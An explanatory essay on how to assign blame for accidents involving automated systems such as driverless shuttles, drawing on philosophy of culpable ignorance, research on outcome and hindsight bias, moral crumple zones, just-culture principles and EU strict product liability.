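The makers of a learning system will often say that they did not know what it would do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) examines this kind of excuse through the example of John, a fitness centre employee who presses what he takes to be a light switch and starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing. She falls and breaks her arm. John did not know what the button did, but suppose he had thrown away the instructions unread. The philosopher Holly Smith calls such an earlier failure a "benighting act" because it leaves the person ignorant later. If John is to blame for throwing them away, most philosophers think his ignorance does not fully excuse him for Mary's injury.

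Philosophers disagree about when people are to blame for their ignorance. *Ethics of ignorance* (Wieland, 2020) describes two rival views. Volitionists think people are culpable for their ignorance only if they were aware that they had to inform themselves better. Attributionists think people are culpable whenever their ignorance comes from a lack of moral concern. Rudy's *A capacitarian account of culpable ignorance* rejects the volitionist view because it relies on too narrow an idea of control, and bases culpability on people's capacities instead.

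The volitionist view would excuse many people. A manager who never thought of wheelchair users could say it also never occurred to her that she should ask about them. On this view, she can be blamed only if she was aware of some earlier failure. If she was ignorant then too, a reviewer has to look for a still earlier one, and may never find a point where blame begins.

The dispute matters less for people with assigned roles. A head of safety can hardly claim she didn't know that finding out about dangers was her job. If she never opened the mailbox where bus drivers reported near misses, she is to blame for not knowing what they had written. But if the company assigned nobody to read it, the blame belongs higher up, with whoever divided the work.

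### How far back blame can reach

In philosophy, "tracing" means grounding responsibility for a present act in an earlier one. *The Truth about Tracing* (Fischer and Tognazzini 2009) uses the standard example of a man who gets drunk at a party and runs over a pedestrian on the way home. By then he is too drunk to react in time, but he could have chosen not to get drunk, and everyone knows that drunk drivers can hit people.

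Manuel Vargas objected that tracing often fails because the person could not have foreseen the later harm. His best-known example is Jeff, who at 15 deliberately makes himself rude and inconsiderate because he thinks it will attract girls. It works, and he stays that way. As a middle-aged manager, he is cruel, without noticing it, when he tells long-standing employees that they have lost their jobs. Jeff seems responsible for this, but no 15-year-old could have foreseen it.

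Fischer and Tognazzini reply that Jeff needed to foresee only that he would treat some people badly at some point, which a boy of 15 could have done. He did not need to foresee these dismissals.

This reply depends heavily on how one describes the harm. Suppose that the careless company's shuttle, which the company never tested with wheelchair users, hits a man on a mobility scooter. A reviewer could describe the accident in at least three ways:

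- The shuttle hits this man on a red scooter at 9:40 on a Tuesday evening.
- The shuttle fails to recognise someone on wheels after dark.
- The shuttle injures someone.

The accident was unforeseeable under the narrowest description and foreseeable by anyone under the broadest. But if we used the broadest description, the company would be to blame for every injury its shuttle ever caused, merely because it once skipped a wheelchair test. It would be to blame even if a passenger broke her wrist when the shuttle braked sharply for a plastic bag, which would have had nothing to do with the missing test.

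Courts have the same difficulty. Witt and Savige (2023), in *Foreseeability Conventions*, report that critics have complained for over a century that a court can call almost any consequence foreseeable or unforeseeable, depending on how it describes the events.

The reviewer can limit this freedom by taking the description from documents written before the accident. If the company's list of hazards includes "fails to recognise a person in its path at night", and the skipped test was meant to control that hazard, the collision with the scooter fits that description and the broken wrist does not. A company should not benefit from keeping a short list, though, so the reviewer must also consider which hazards a competent team would have listed. If an injury can't be traced to the skipped test, the company is still to blame for skipping the test, but not for that injury.

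Blame can also pass from one person to another. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks describe a factory where a machine injures a worker because safety officers and managers failed to put crucial protections in place. The machine's operators were involved in the accident but are excused because the protections were not their job. The safety officers and managers are indirectly to blame. Likewise, engineers may be indirectly to blame for a driverless car's crash if their negligence caused it. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks add that people who deliberately use a machine to escape blame are still to blame, because they set up the arrangement. This is true in principle, but a reviewer may find it hard to prove what they intended.

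### How knowing the outcome distorts a review

Everyone who makes these judgments already knows the outcome. *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) reports five studies in which students judged other people's decisions about medical treatment and money. In one case, a man chose an 80% chance of $300 over a certain $200. The gamble was worth $240 on average, which makes it a reasonable choice for someone who can afford to lose. On a scale from −30 to +30, the students rated his decision at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost.

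Another case concerned a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His doctor decided to operate. The students understood that they had all the relevant information the decision-makers had, so they could not learn anything from the outcome about what a doctor should have known. The outcome still influenced their ratings, an effect psychologists call outcome bias. The first of the five studies had only 20 participants, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated it with 692 people and again found that participants rated the same decision higher when it had turned out well.

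Hindsight bias is a different error, in which people who know what happened overestimate how likely it was. Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in a 1975 paper, reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003). Participants read about an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and estimated how likely each of four outcomes had been. One group did not learn the result, and the other four each read that a different outcome had occurred. The group that did not learn the result gave a British victory an average probability of 34%, while the group that read that the British had won gave it 57%.

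The evidence for hindsight bias is mixed. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one successful replication of Fischhoff's work, with 890 people, and two failed ones. A Brazilian study with 431 people found no significant difference between those who knew the outcome and those who did not. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found a small average correlation of 0.17, which would mean that knowing the outcome explains about 3% of the variation in people's estimates.

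A 1995 experiment by the legal scholars Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski is closer to an accident review. Some participants decided whether a city should take a precaution against flooding, and three quarters thought a flood too unlikely to justify it. Others judged the same evidence after being told that a flood had happened, and more than half thought the city had been negligent not to take the precaution. Telling people about hindsight bias and asking them to resist it made no significant difference.

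Comparing a case with one that ended differently may work better than warnings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes experiments in which Markus Kneer and Edouard Machery showed people two versions of a story that differed only in the outcome. Most participants judged the two agents equally blameworthy. People who saw only one version, as reviewers of a fatal crash normally do, blamed the agent more when the outcome was worse, almost entirely because they inferred that the agent had been more negligent.

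### A procedure for reviewers

A reviewer can guard against these errors by taking the questions in a fixed order:

1. Fix the moment of the decision, and collect what people knew by then or could have found out with reasonable effort.
2. Reconstruct the standard that applied, using the law, professional codes, good practice elsewhere and the company's own safety case.
3. Examine the evidence for releasing the system and every recorded objection, and ask whether the evidence justified confidence.
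4. Write down whether the company met its duty.
5. Ask whether meeting the duty would have prevented the harm or made it less likely.
6. Ask, for each person involved, whether a justification or an excuse applies.

Ideally, the people carrying out the first four steps would not know there had been an accident. An investigator could give them the files for five releases, one of which ended in a death, and ask them to assess all five. This is impossible after a famous crash, but a regulator could do it for most injuries. Even reviewers who know the outcome can ask whether they would have approved the same file if nobody had been hurt.

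Reviewers usually have more than one decision to judge. A company decides to release a system, to install each update, and to keep running the system after each warning. Cruise, for example, might have had good reason to release its driverless cars and still have been wrong to keep them on the road once it knew that one had dragged a woman.

In the second step, common practice is useful evidence but does not determine how much care was required. In an American case from 1932, two tugboats without working radios lost their barges in a storm that a weather broadcast would have warned them about. Few tugs carried radios, but the court held the owners liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an obvious precaution. Similarly, if no shuttle company tests with wheelchair users, all of them may be failing in their duty.

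Reviewers should take particular care with engineers' earlier warnings, because after a crash the one that predicted it looks like proof of negligence. Suppose engineers sent 200 safety warnings that year and 195 concerned problems that turned out to be harmless. The reviewer should compare the company's response to the fatal warning with its response to the others. If the company investigated every warning promptly and closed this one for good reasons, it may have met its duty even though the engineer was right. If it ignored them all, it breached its duty each time, including when the problem turned out to be harmless. If it has no record of how it responded, the reviewer should count that against it, since the company had to be able to show its grounds before the release.

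The fifth question often has only a probable answer. If the wheelchair test would have had a 60% chance of revealing the flaw, the company cannot defend itself by saying the test might have missed it, because skipping the test took away a 60% chance of preventing the death.

### Blame for the nearest person

The public rarely judges failures in such an order. People often blame the person nearest the machine, whom Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, calls a moral crumple zone. By taking the blame, this person protects the technology's reputation, whereas a car's crumple zone protects the driver.

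One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor core, and managers had known for weeks about the filter problem that led to the accident.

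Another case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and one of the pilots pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it. News reports concentrated on the pilots' confusion, but Airbus already knew the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, though not yet on this aircraft. Elish adds that pilots who mostly monitor an autopilot lose practice at flying by hand, so the automation had made them worse at the task they suddenly had to do.

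Elish does not claim that these people made no mistakes or that the pattern is universal. When the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. The operators could not see the malfunction, and by the time the story became public, months of inquiry had pointed to the manufacturer. After the Tempe crash, by contrast, the local police chief suggested within days that Uber was probably not at fault and that the operator might face charges.

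A few selected accidents cannot show how common moral crumple zones are, but experiments provide some support for the idea. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people about imaginary crashes that killed a pedestrian while a human and a machine shared control of the car. When only one of the two made a mistake, participants blamed whichever one had erred more. When both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less than they otherwise would have.

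Cars with nobody at the wheel seem to produce a different bias. *Public Perception and Autonomous Vehicle Liability* (De Freitas et al., 2025) studied imaginary crashes that another driver had caused. Participants held the maker of a driverless car more liable than the maker or driver of an ordinary car in the same position, because they more readily imagined what the driverless car could have done to avoid the crash. A company may therefore get too little blame when an employee is in the car and too much when there isn't one. Remote workers may become the next crumple zone. When a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus because a remote worker had wrongly told it that the signals were off, it would have been easy to blame the worker and overlook the design of the question the worker was asked.

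### Blame, reporting and the incentive to take care

Many safety experts think that blaming people for an accident, even when they are at fault, can make future accidents more likely. People who expect punishment hide their mistakes, so nobody else learns from them. International aviation rules therefore make prevention the only purpose of an accident investigation, and American courts may not admit the NTSB's own accident reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages.

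Danish air traffic control provides evidence for this view. In 2001 Denmark made reports of aviation incidents confidential and protected those who filed them from punishment. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. The service could now investigate hundreds of incidents that it would previously not have heard about, though this does not show that flying became safer. Anyone who failed to report an incident could still face a penalty.

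The opposing worry is that people who cannot be blamed will take less care. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci raised it about the makers of AI, and there is a little evidence from ordinary driving. In the 1970s, several American states restricted lawsuits after car accidents and required each driver's own insurer to pay. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia estimated in 2004 that these laws increased traffic deaths, but David Loughran of RAND had found no such effect in 2001. Drivers have a strong reason to avoid crashes whatever their liability, because they may die in them. An executive who approves a driverless fleet does not face that risk, so the worry is more serious for companies.

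The two claims largely concern different people and different acts. An engineer who reports her own coding mistake should be safe from punishment, because the company needs the report. There is no reason to protect a company that ignores her report or conceals it from a regulator.

Safety experts call this kind of arrangement a just culture. EU aviation law has used the term since 2014 for a culture that does not punish front-line staff for actions in keeping with their experience and training, but does not tolerate gross negligence or wilful violations. To tell acceptable actions from unacceptable ones, the psychologist James Reason recommended asking whether another person with the same training would probably have done the same in that situation. If so, replacing the person would not prevent the next accident.

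Hindsight can also bias that test, and the test can excuse bad habits that everyone shares. Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, argues that the main difficulty is who gets to decide whether an act was an honest mistake. If a shuttle company's managers decide, they can describe a remote worker's error as gross negligence and their own staffing cuts as a reasonable judgment. Someone outside the chain of command should therefore decide and apply the same test to the managers.

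### Paying without fault

Injured people need money whether or not anyone was careless. If compensation depended on fault, the woman in the wheelchair would have to prove what went on inside a software company, and the victim of a flaw that nobody could have found would get nothing. Strict liability avoids both problems. Nagel remarked that strict liability may have its uses in law but seems irrational as a moral position. That is a good reason not to treat an order to pay as a finding of blame, but not a reason to oppose the payment. The company earns money from the shuttle and can insure against accidents much more easily than a pedestrian can.

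New EU product liability rules apply from 9 December 2026, while the old ones continue to cover products already on the market. A manufacturer must compensate people injured by a defective product, even if the manufacturer was not negligent. The rules expressly treat software, including AI, as a product. The injured person must normally prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but a court can presume a defect if the company withholds evidence the court ordered it to disclose. The court can also presume a defect if one is likely and technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

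After the sale, the manufacturer remains liable for defects caused by its own updates, or by its failure to supply an update needed for safety, while the product is still under its control. This fits the prospective duty to keep a system safe in service better than a rule based only on the product's condition at the time of sale.

These rules still do not cover every accident. The man who fell off the wall was not harmed by a defect, so these rules would give his family no claim against the manufacturer. A company can also defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may exclude this defence in some cases. Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes it easier for many victims to get compensation. If a listed automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer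 pays the victim first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible.

Strict liability also gives companies a reason to prevent harm, since they pay for it even when a court would find their precautions adequate. But the careless company whose shuttle has not yet hit anyone pays nothing, because there is no victim to bring a claim. An inspector who asks to see its night-time tests could discover the breach before anyone is hit.
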